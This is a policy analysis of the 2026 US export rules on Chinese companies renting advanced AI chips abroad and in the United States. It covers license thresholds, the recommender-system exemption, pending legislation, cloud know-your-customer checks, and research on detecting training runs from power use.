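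It is still unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all PRC-headquartered customers together. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 B200s from the same data center, each has 7.2 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 21.6 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary refers to data centers that supply computing power "to companies" with Chinese headquarters, but its description of § 744.24(a)(1) refers to "an entity". The law firms' descriptions differ in the same way. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to power provided to an entity, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies.

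The word "aggregate" could mean adding up the chips or adding up the customers. The control applies to what a data center provides, which slightly favors counting all the customers together. A cautious operator will do so until BIS explains what it meant.

Whether BIS counts customers separately or together makes no difference for a frontier run, since one customer would exceed the threshold hundreds of times over. It matters more for developers who need a few thousand chips. If BIS counts each customer separately, a developer could try to rent 300 chips through each of ten companies. Using subsidiaries would be easy to detect, because anyone who checked would find their common parent, but using companies with no visible connection might work. If BIS adds all the customers together, splitting the order within one data center would not help, provided that the operator recognizes the companies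 as Chinese.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online retailers and social media companies use to predict which product a shopper will buy or which video a viewer will watch. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also means BIS does not have to license the everyday business of Chinese shopping and video apps, which need large numbers of chips near their customers around the world.

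The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so a data center can't tell from the hardware which a customer is doing. Many recommender systems now also use neural networks similar to those in language models. The exemption therefore depends on what the customer tells the operator, and on how well the operator can check it.

It is also unclear how BIS would count chips when a rental includes both exempt and non-exempt uses. Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 B200s in Thailand, using 700 for its shopping app, which is exempt, and 300 for a chatbot, which is not. The chatbot's chips total 10.8 million TPP, just below the threshold. If BIS counts only those chips, nobody needs a license, but if it counts all 1,000, the company has three times the permitted amount. Even under the first method, moving another 50 chips to the chatbot would be a change of use that requires a license.

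For frontier training, the exemption may be a more serious weakness than the threshold. BIS describes the exemption without a size limit, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent tens of thousands of chips to run recommendation systems. Secretly using them to train a language model at night without a license would violate the rule, but the company would already have access to the chips, and the operator would be used to seeing them busy.

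### Services that began before the rule

Many Chinese companies were already renting when the rule took effect. Under § 744.24(b)(3), data centers that were providing them with significant computing power before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, gives the same deadline. A separate 30-day provision lets some shipments already on their way go ahead.

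Operators must obtain the license, not just apply for it, within the 90 days. The EAR normally allow the government up to 90 days to decide on an application, so one submitted in December could still be pending at the deadline. The public comment period closes on 19 January, which leaves BIS about four weeks to correct the provision before it takes effect.

An operator that carries on without a license will "face future export restrictions". This is a severe threat to a hyperscaler, which has to keep buying new chips to stay in business. A small data center operator that already has all the chips it wants, and a seven-year contract with a Chinese customer, has less to fear. It could keep the customer and do without new American chips, at least until the old ones become obsolete.

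The wording is also odd when applied to a data center that was already serving a Chinese customer before 19 November. If it continues, nobody exports a chip or changes its use, so it is hard to see which transaction the license would authorize. This may explain why the stated consequence is a loss of future supplies rather than a fine, which would require BIS to identify a violation.

In the rule, BIS also makes several claims about the legal status of past deployments that PRC-headquartered companies could access remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If shipments to such data centers already needed a license, the companies involved may have broken the law years ago. That would give them good reason to cooperate with BIS now, even if they doubted it would win in court.

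Operators have a strong defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said twice that selling computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the EAR, and Wiley Rein concludes that, before the new rule, the controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to places where the chips themselves would need a license. A possible counterargument is that BIS describes the older requirement as covering exports of chips "for" PRC-headquartered entities. If a Japanese company buys 15,000 chips to fulfill a contract with Tencent, they are in some sense for Tencent. But BIS would probably not have needed § 744.24 if the older requirement had clearly covered such contracts.

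### The separate requirement for five countries

The other license requirement now applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for and with no TPP threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptably high. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

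BIS also wants the governments of these and other countries to act against evasion. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate it, and it threatens them with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system. BIS could also add foreign companies that take part in it to the Entity List.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license for chips that they will receive or use. Instead, the exporter, reexporter or transferor has to file reports. Gayed calls this "a clean carve-out" that favors American companies over foreign competitors. He is right about the five countries: a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a license before it can add chips, while Microsoft or Amazon operating there does not. But § 744.24 contains no such exemption, so American hyperscalers are not exempt from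 the whole rule, as investors who read only about the carve-out could easily think.

The carve-out could even make the hyperscalers more important to Chinese developers. If local companies struggle to get chips, American companies will probably build more of the new capacity in Southeast Asia. Gayed notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the computing power hyperscalers could install in more than 120 countries. With that rule gone, they can build as much as they want in Malaysia, and only § 744.24 restricts Chinese customers' access to those chips.

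The carve-out applies only to these five countries. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also restored the older license requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Japan is not on any of these lists. A data center there can still import chips without a license unless it plans to rent enough of them to Chinese customers.

### An example: 2,000 chips in Malaysia

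Suppose an American hyperscaler wants to rent 2,000 B200s in its Malaysian data center to the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company. The subsidiary will use them to train a language model.

The five-country requirement does not apply, although both Malaysia and Singapore are on the list. An American company will receive the chips in Malaysia, so the rule requires reports instead of a license. The subsidiary's Singapore address does not matter because no chips are going there.

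The 2023 headquarters requirement probably doesn't apply either. It would if the subsidiary bought the chips, but here the hyperscaler keeps them. (This is where BIS's claims about past deployments could cause trouble.)

Section 744.24 does apply. The data center is abroad, the renter's ultimate parent is in China, and 2,000 × 36,000 comes to 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Training a language model is not a recommender system. Somebody therefore needs a license, and the timing decides who:

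- If the hyperscaler signs the contract before the chips ship, whoever exports or reexports them needs a license, provided that it knows about the contract.
- If the chips are already in Malaysia serving other customers, the hyperscaler needs a license before it gives the subsidiary access.
- If the subsidiary was already using them before 19 November 2026, the hyperscaler has until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.

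Changing one fact at a time shows how differently the two requirements work:

| Operator and site | Rental | Five-country license for new chips? | § 744.24 license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hyperscaler, Malaysia | 2,000 B200s to the Singapore subsidiary | No, but reports | Yes |
| American hyperscaler, Malaysia | 300 B200s to the subsidiary | No, but reports | No, unless other Chinese customers count |
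| Malaysian company, Malaysia | 2,000 B200s to the subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | 2,000 B200s to a Dutch bank | Yes | No |
| Japanese company, Japan | 2,000 B200s to the subsidiary | No | Yes |
| American hyperscaler, Virginia | 2,000 B200s to the subsidiary | No | No |

### What is still uncertain

BIS can clear up the counting problems fairly easily. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be major topics in the public comments. BIS could respond in a revised rule, or sooner in published guidance, as it did in May on the headquarters test. One example with two Chinese customers would settle whether BIS counts them together.

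The headquarters test may be harder to clarify. A Chinese start-up could move its head office to Singapore and keep most of its engineers in Beijing. If its founders own it directly, it might have no parent company in China. Data centers must look for Chinese ownership and control as part of their due diligence, but the license requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered. An operator could discover that Chinese citizens control a customer and still not know whether it needs a license. BIS could define "headquartered" by where a company's managers and staff work. Otherwise, the question may not be settled until there is an enforcement case.

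The February deadline will show how serious BIS is about existing rentals. If operators in Japan and Indonesia keep serving large Chinese customers without a license, BIS will have to cut off their chip supply or leave its threat unenforced.

The biggest unknown for the block on frontier training is how BIS will use its discretion over licenses. It could start approving large training runs without amending § 744.24, and outsiders might not find out quickly, because US law generally keeps individual license applications confidential. The first clues may come from Chinese companies' financial reports, cloud companies' announcements or questions from Congress.

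## Renting inside the United States

A Chinese company's large rental of computing power in Malaysia now needs a license, which BIS can refuse, but the same rental in Virginia usually doesn't need one. The chips stay in the United States, so they aren't exported, and BIS has told cloud companies since 2009 that selling computing time is not an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires a license for chips bound for data centers "wherever located", but only when somebody exports or reexports the chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. Shipping a server from a Taiwanese factory to Virginia is an import, so the requirement does not apply.

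The rule could still affect a rental in Virginia indirectly, because BIS counts linked data centers together. If it treated a hyperscaler's sites in Virginia and Ireland as linked, Chinese customers in Virginia could push the two sites over the threshold, and the next shipment of chips to Ireland would need a license. BIS probably doesn't intend this, since it describes the rule as aimed at overseas data centers, but a cautious hyperscaler might still ask BIS to confirm.

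Chinese companies may not have to rent. Tan notes that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company is a subsidiary of a foreign parent. Under export law, a Chinese company that needs a license to receive one H100 in Singapore could therefore buy thousands through a subsidiary in Texas. Rogelberg also describes campuses that foreign companies build through subsidiaries. Such a campus would defeat the purpose of barring hyperscalers from renting to Chinese companies, without breaking that rule.

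### What BIS told the cloud companies

In October 2008 a company asked BIS about cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied the following January in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts one company has described. BIS wrote that the provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the EAR don't cover the service. They do cover any controlled software or technical manuals the provider sends with it.

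The company also asked about the data that customers produce on rented machines, which for a developer training a model is the finished model. BIS answered that the cloud company is not the exporter when a customer sends this data abroad, because the customer gets the main benefit. A customer in Beijing isn't the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States. So even if BIS controlled the model file itself, the cloud company would not normally have to apply for a license.

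Two other answers fit today's cloud less well. BIS said that a provider need not ask about a customer's nationality, since the service falls outside the EAR. It also declined to apply certain limits on who could use exported computers, because cloud customers shared a pool of machines and nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. That was a fair description of the cloud in 2009, but a developer training a large model today usually gets thousands of chips to itself for months, and the provider knows which ones.

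BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers foreign customers who run a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS again found that no software is exported, even if the customer is a foreign government.

Advisory opinions are a weak basis for an industry of this size. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that they depend on the facts of each request and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. For instance, the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that providers couldn't see what their customers were running, but a hyperscaler that helps a customer plan a cluster of 60,000 chips can hardly claim that.

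Even so, BIS probably can't close the gap just by withdrawing the letters. BIS's main reason for them, that the provider ships nothing, holds no matter how much the provider knows. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also limits BIS. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the Act lets the president control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. Senator McCormick, who wants the gap closed, has said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote training.

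### The rules that still apply

An American company sometimes needs a license to provide a service that the EAR don't otherwise cover. BIS explained in the 2009 opinion that § 744.6 requires a "U.S. person" to get a license before performing any contract or service that it knows will directly assist with missiles in certain countries, including China, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS said that this requirement applies to cloud computing.

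In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on AI training. BIS (2025) listed three activities that may need a license when they help to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another covered country:

- shipping advanced chips to a cloud provider
- transferring chips that are already abroad to a new use or user
- providing support or services as a U.S. person

Only the last of these can apply to training in a Virginia data center, since the others require a shipment or a foreign transfer. Even then, the American company must know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, although BIS warned companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding such knowledge.

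The condition about military intelligence is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, such as a public chatbot that a Chinese company trains in Virginia. Chinese intelligence officers might well use the finished chatbot. If that possibility were enough to trigger the condition, hardly any Chinese developer could train on an American cloud, and the condition would have little purpose. The more natural reading is that it applies only when the hyperscaler has specific reasons for suspicion, such as a customer's known ties to an intelligence service. Tan, writing a year after the statement, still called rentals by Chinese companies "perfectly legal", including those inside the United States. *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the statement isn't binding in the way a regulation is, but interprets the May 2025 guidance as a sign that BIS will scrutinize all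 dealings in advanced chips.

BIS could try to extend its controls on U.S. persons to cloud training. In October 2022, it used such controls to require Americans to get a license before helping advanced chip factories in China, partly because the chips could contribute to weapons. It could base a similar rule on the 2025 statement, in which BIS already argues that access to the chips "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses. This might be the quickest way to block the training without Congress, but it would be legally risky because BIS would be treating ordinary commercial training as support for weapons or spying.

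The Entity List limits cloud rental less than its reputation suggests, because it restricts the items that a listed company can receive, and computing time is not an item. TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech* relays a Financial Times report that blacklisted Chinese companies were renting technology they were not allowed to buy, some AI groups through intermediaries. In its 2025 statement, BIS threatened to list foreign companies that train models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies broke no rule. Listing would make it harder for them to buy chips, but it would not by itself stop an American cloud from serving them.

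Sanctions are different because they cover services directly. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers them, and BIS reminded the company in 2009 that it might need a Treasury license to serve some places or people. Without any new law, the Treasury could stop every American cloud from serving a particular Chinese company by putting it on the main sanctions list. But that would also end almost all of that Chinese company's other business with Americans. The Treasury seems unlikely to do this to one of China's largest technology companies just to stop it from renting chips.

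### How much Chinese companies rent there

The American share of China's remote access is about 13 percent, and the Center for Technology and Statecraft attributes most of it to ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok. Rogelberg reports the center's estimate that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

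Even the low figure is large by the standard that BIS applies abroad. If the chips perform like B200s, 10,000 of them have a TPP of 360 million, thirty times the level at which a data center in Malaysia would need a license. (Whether 60,000 chips could train a frontier model is a separate matter.)

How much computing power Chinese companies rent is uncertain because cloud companies don't publish the figures and, as far as the researcher Cassia King knows, don't report them to the US government either. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated limits on the worldwide total. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that American frontier labs use. That left about 9 million that Chinese companies could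 conceivably rent. Known deals gave a lower limit of 670,000, which King thinks is probably closer to the truth. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk ran a simulation and estimated about a million.

These numbers allow a rough check on the center's. By TPP, 60,000 B200s equal about 136,000 H100s. If they make up most of the 13 percent, China's total remote access is between about one and two million H100s. That is a little above the estimates King favors, as expected seven months later in a growing market. The agreement is reassuring but weak evidence, because all these researchers may be relying on some of the same news reports.

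Rogelberg cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that China's investment in using American data center computing will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At $80,000 per chip, the price implied by Tencent's contract in Japan, ByteDance's 60,000 chips would cost $4.8 billion, and even 200,000 would cost only $16 billion. Either Chinese companies use far more chips in the United States than the center thinks, or the SemiAnalysis figure includes something else, such as construction or multi-year contracts. The second seems likelier, but the gap is a reason not to treat 60,000 as a ceiling.

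Some of the chips may not be used to train Chinese AI. ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's US business, as Rogelberg points out, and choosing videos for millions of Americans takes a lot of computing. If that business is using the chips, the rental hardly counts as Chinese, since a 19.9 percent shareholder is not normally a parent company. ByteDance could also be using the chips to place advertisements or to run finished models for customers outside China. An outsider who knows only the number of chips can't tell which of these uses they serve.

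Chinese developers seem to have done their most important training outside the United States. Tan finds that Alibaba and ByteDance relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced language models, and suspects that they feared American surveillance. They may also have struggled to find enough capacity in the United States, where American AI labs have taken up much of the best, or worried that Congress would cut off their access partway through a five-year lease.

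Those reasons applied when renting in Malaysia or Japan needed no license. The 13 percent figure is for that market, and it could rise quickly now that large rentals in those countries need a license.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The EAR already cover the chips in a Virginia data center, as they cover nearly everything in the United States. BIS can require a license for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of those chips, but not for remote access to them. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list.

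Under the definition quoted by Latham & Watkins, remote access means that a foreign person in one place uses an item under US jurisdiction in another, over the internet, a cloud service or some other network. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, a lower bar than the "knowledge" that BIS must show under the November rule. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

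The act would let BIS require licenses for this kind of access and, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes, penalize companies that provide it without one. But the act would not itself prohibit any rental, so ByteDance could keep renting in Virginia unless BIS restricted it. The act specifies no chip, country or threshold, and it leaves BIS to decide what needs a license and how to review applications. BIS might later bar all large rentals to Chinese companies, restrict only training for weapons, or write no rule at all.

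The phrase "foreign person" may cause trouble because the EAR generally treat a company incorporated in the United States as American, whoever owns it. If ByteDance rented through a Delaware subsidiary, the customer on the contract would be a U.S. person, although engineers who logged in from Beijing would still be foreign. BIS could look instead at who uses the chips, but it would have to say so.

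The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee, where Latham & Watkins reported in March that it was awaiting action. Freshfields described it as still pending at the end of July. The Senate text is more detailed about what remote access includes, such as training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. These examples may indicate where BIS would start.

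Congress has little time to pass the act, which lapses if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The House would then have to pass it a third time, with different members. That would still leave time for BIS to act before the end of 2028, or even 2027, because it can move fast when it wants to. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented chips overseas, after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. The rule on overseas data centers followed about three months later.

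### What the defense bill contains

Freshfields suggested in July that the Remote Access Security Act could become law as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which members of Congress use to carry measures that might not pass alone. This year's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes measures unrelated to defense, such as a water projects act and a Fix Our Forests Act.

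The House defense bill also contains three bills on chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a news summary of a Bloomberg report. Together they would limit exports of chips and the machines that make them. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got one of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's version in July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

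The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three measures that AIAIAI.FYI names. That is a bad sign for its supporters but not conclusive, because news summaries tend to name only the best-known parts of a long bill, and a clause on remote access could be in another measure. If the bill deals only with exports, renting chips in Virginia will remain as lawful as before, and Chinese companies may have more reason to do it because chips will be harder to buy.

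Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary that draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that the US defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then go to both chambers for final votes.

### What would settle the point

Whether BIS gets authority over remote access this year depends on the final text Congress passes. If BIS doesn't get it, the next useful evidence may come on 17 December, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee, to which the Senate referred the act. Senators could ask him whether the department believes existing law lets it stop a Chinese company from training a model in Virginia, and whether it wants to.

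Even with new authority, BIS would have to take two steps to block this training. It would have to require a license for large cloud rentals in the United States to PRC-headquartered companies, and then refuse the applications for frontier training. Case-by-case review would leave the outcome open, as it does abroad.

The amount of renting is, in principle, easier to establish. ByteDance's American providers know how many chips it rents, and they may know whether it uses them in one large cluster or many small ones. If Congress or BIS required the hyperscalers to report both facts, officials could replace a range of 10,000 to 200,000 chips with an actual count, and would have a much better idea of whether anyone is training at frontier scale.

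## Whether cloud companies can tell who is renting and what for

A hyperscaler knows how many chips each customer rents because it bills for them. But the November 2026 rule also depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and whether the chips run an exempt recommender system. The hyperscaler may not know either of these, and a customer trying to evade the rule won't volunteer the information.

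Banks guard against money laundering with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies supplying computing power above a threshold run similar checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also require them to log each customer's use, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers.

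Such checks ought to work fairly well on an order big enough to train a frontier model, but much less well on an order for a few hundred chips.

### Checks before the lease begins

A provider first checks the customer's identity, using its registered name, address, business license and a contact person. This identifies a Chinese company that applies under its own name, as Tencent did in Japan. But Tencent's contract was legal and it had no reason to hide. Companies may be less open now that large rentals abroad need a license.

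Many cloud accounts get less scrutiny than that. The Commerce Department asked in 2021 what American providers collected from new customers. Practice varied, but providers normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). That may be enough for an account that anyone can open online with a credit card, but nobody rents 10,000 Blackwell chips through an account like that.

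Registration papers show that a company exists but don't show its purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists warning signs for chip sellers that cloud companies could also use. They include a virtual office, a residential address, almost no online presence, and a website whose English version differs suspiciously from the original. BIS also suggests checking whether the company was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began. This is a weak sign on its own, since many honest AI start-ups are just as young.

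The provider next traces the customer's shareholders, and their shareholders, until it reaches a parent that nobody else controls. Company registers and annual reports will usually reveal an ordinary subsidiary's parent. They are less useful if the chain runs through a country that keeps owners' names confidential, or if the registered owner is holding the shares for someone else. BIS considers it a warning sign if a customer refuses to say where its ultimate parent is based. The ownership check also misses contractors, such as a Singaporean-owned company that trains models for a Beijing laboratory.

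The provider also uses software to check the names of the customer, its owners and its directors against US sanctions lists and the Entity List. The check takes seconds and can flag a company that shares an address with a listed one, but it can't catch a new company with a new name or a Chinese developer that the US government has never listed. A match on the Entity List doesn't by itself make the rental illegal, but it is a good reason to investigate the customer further.

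Partly owned companies complicate screening. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies on the list, and called for extra diligence where a listed company held a smaller stake but might still have control, as MassPoint's *New BIS "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) explains. Tan notes that Washington walked back the extension in a one-year truce with Beijing. A provider therefore has to check both who owns the customer and which version of the rule applies at the time.

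Payments and network connections can contradict what a customer has said about itself. A cloud company has reason to question a self-described Singaporean bank that pays from an unrelated company's account in Hong Kong, or one whose engineers all log in from Beijing. But a virtual private network can hide where a user is, as Tan points out, and a front company can pay from its own local account. Working hours don't help distinguish Singapore from Beijing, because the two cities share a time zone. These signals also cast suspicion on legitimate customers, since many foreign companies employ engineers in China.

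Finally, the provider can require the customer to answer its questions in the contract. BIS recommends that chip sellers get a signed statement of where the customer and its parent have their headquarters, and a promise to obey the export rules and impose them on the customer's own customers. A cloud company could add a ban on unapproved reselling and a right to cut off anyone who lied. A determined liar will sign all of this, but the statement still forces a careless customer to check, gives the provider grounds to end the lease, and makes it harder for the customer to plead ignorance later.

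Signed statements don't excuse a provider that ignores other evidence. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warns that failing to build the 2025 warning signs into internal policies could count against a company in an enforcement case.

### The proposal to make the checks compulsory

The US government has been trying to write know-your-customer (KYC) rules for the cloud since before Chinese companies renting AI chips became a concern. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Secretary to propose such rules for "infrastructure as a service", the industry's name for renting out servers and storage on which customers run their own software. The order was aimed at hackers who launched attacks from rented American servers and moved on before investigators could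 identify them.

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 added a second duty, under which American providers would have to tell the government when a foreigner used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. BIS combined the two orders in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Chinese competition as a particular focus, according to ITPro's *US proposes new 'know-your-customer' restrictions on cloud providers*.

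The proposal would have required every American provider to have a program for identifying its foreign customers. *Cloud Services Compliance* (Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, 2024) lists the information the program would have collected, including names, addresses, sources of payment and IP addresses. The provider would also have had to identify a customer's beneficial owners, including anyone with at least 25 percent of the company. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify their own customers to minimum standards, and the American provider would have been responsible for ensuring that the resellers complied.

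Providers would have had to report a foreign customer's training run whenever they had "knowledge" of it, and the report would have included at least the customer's identity and the run's existence. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* gives a definition of "knowledge" much like the one in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Secretary could also have restricted the accounts of foreigners who used American clouds for hacking, or of customers from countries where many people did.

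The proposal never became law, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, so his administration could revive them without contradicting its decision to revoke Biden's.

The November 2026 rule covers some of the same ground but has a different reach:

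| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | American cloud companies and resellers of their services | Data centers outside the United States, whoever runs them |
| Customers who matter | All foreigners | Companies headquartered in China or another covered country |
| Large training runs | Report those that could help hackers | License, if the rental exceeds the threshold |
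| Status | Not finalized | In force |

Under the proposal, officials would have learned the customer's name and that a training run was taking place. They currently have no routine source for either. The proposal would not have stopped a Chinese company from training in Virginia. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires "robust due diligence" abroad, and its 2025 guidance is a sensible starting point for that, but the bureau wrote it mainly for companies that ship chips.

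Little public evidence shows how Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle each check a large AI customer. Providers say they do not monitor what customers run, a practice Tan attributes partly to privacy. This is only a policy, and a provider could change it for only its largest customers.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

A cloud provider can infer a lot about what a customer plans to do from the order. Training a large model requires thousands of chips on one fast network, whereas a company that serves a chatbot or ranks videos can use smaller groups of chips in several cities, close to its users. A customer who orders 20,000 tightly linked chips in one building is therefore probably training a large model.

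Once the lease begins, the provider can monitor how heavily the chips are used. Training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for several days to several months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Running a finished model, called inference, peaks at a comparable power, but the load rises and falls unpredictably with users' requests. During training, most network traffic stays inside the cluster, whereas an app has to keep sending answers to its users.

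BIS already uses electricity as a rough guide to a data center's size. Its 2025 guidance singles out data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, 10 megawatts is enough for 10,000 B200s, about thirty times the number that triggers the November rule, or for about fifty racks of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, which draw 190 to 230 kilowatts each. An operator can't overlook a load of that size because it has to arrange the power supply and cooling.

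Other technical signs are less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers numerical precision an unreliable way to tell training from inference because developers have trained large models at low precision. Training keeps changing the model's parameters in the chips' memory, which might be a better sign, but the same report estimates that a method for monitoring those changes could be up to three years away. Such monitoring would also come much closer to exposing the customer's secrets to the provider than an electricity meter does.

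### Telling training from other work

Researchers have made more progress with power draw. In each training step, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, so power draw rises and falls at a fairly steady rate. In a large run, each cycle takes about a second. Inference lacks this regular pattern because requests of different lengths keep arriving and finishing.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole data center could detect the pulse in power use that training produces. Training runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links clog, so the researchers adapted a sonar method that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings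 of inference. It needed only two meter readings a second.

They also report two earlier results from measurements taken closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a very fast current probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from both inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own once-a-second measurements, such as power and memory use, and identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads when someone deliberately disguised them.

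Disguise worked less well against the data center meter. The best strategy that Kimpson and colleagues found still failed at least 87 percent of the time over a full day. In small experiments, it also took roughly two to three times as much computing power, or more, to get the same result, which would noticeably raise the bill for a customer who pays by the chip.

These figures are encouraging, but the main ones come from simulated data centers in which one job accounted for 90 percent of the peak AI load, while a hyperscaler's building may hold dozens of customers. However, the researchers assumed that the data center's operator was hiding the training from an outside inspector. A hyperscaler checking on a customer has a much easier job, since it owns the building and can meter that customer's racks separately.

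If a provider checked each five-minute period separately, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about three false alarms a day for every honest customer, because a day has 288 such periods. The provider would do better to judge a whole day's record at once. The 87 percent figure assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, which would mean about one false alarm a day for a thousand honest clusters, and staff could handle that by telephone.

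Recommender systems are a harder case because their owners also have to train them in repeated steps on many chips, so a meter that detects training can't show whether the exemption applies. Kimpson and colleagues also found that other work with a similar cycle could set off their detector.

It may help for cloud providers to ask customers what they intend to run and then look for departures from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests two detectors on five-second recordings of the current that a chip draws. One learns from labeled examples of AI training, while the other learns only what the declared work looks like. The second suits a customer who claims to be running a shopping app, as long as the provider can first record the app doing its ordinary work. If the customer has been training a language model from the first day, the provider will record that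 training instead of the app.

A provider can also check whether a customer's stated use is plausible. A company that rents 30,000 chips to run a recommendation system should have an app with enough users to need them, and some of the load should follow those users' waking hours.

### A laboratory behind a shell company

Suppose a Beijing laboratory wants to train a language model on 2,000 B200s, six times the number that needs a license. An associate sets up a Singapore company that rents the chips from a Malaysian reseller, which rents them from an American hyperscaler with a data center in Malaysia.

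| Party | What it sees | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | The reseller, its payments, and 2,000 linked chips running hard for months | The name of the reseller's customer |
| Reseller | A Singapore company, its papers and its bank account | Who funds and directs that company |
| Singapore company | The laboratory and its plans | Little that matters |
| BIS | Reports on the chips that went to the hyperscaler | That anyone has rented them, and for whom |

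The hyperscaler could tell from the cluster's behavior that someone was training a model, but not that the laboratory was in Beijing. The reseller is better placed to find that out, because it deals directly with the Singapore company. The lease is worth $160 million at the price in Tencent's contract, about $80,000 a chip. A year-old company with a virtual office and no product doesn't normally have that much money. But the reseller earns nothing by asking, and it may accept a signed statement.

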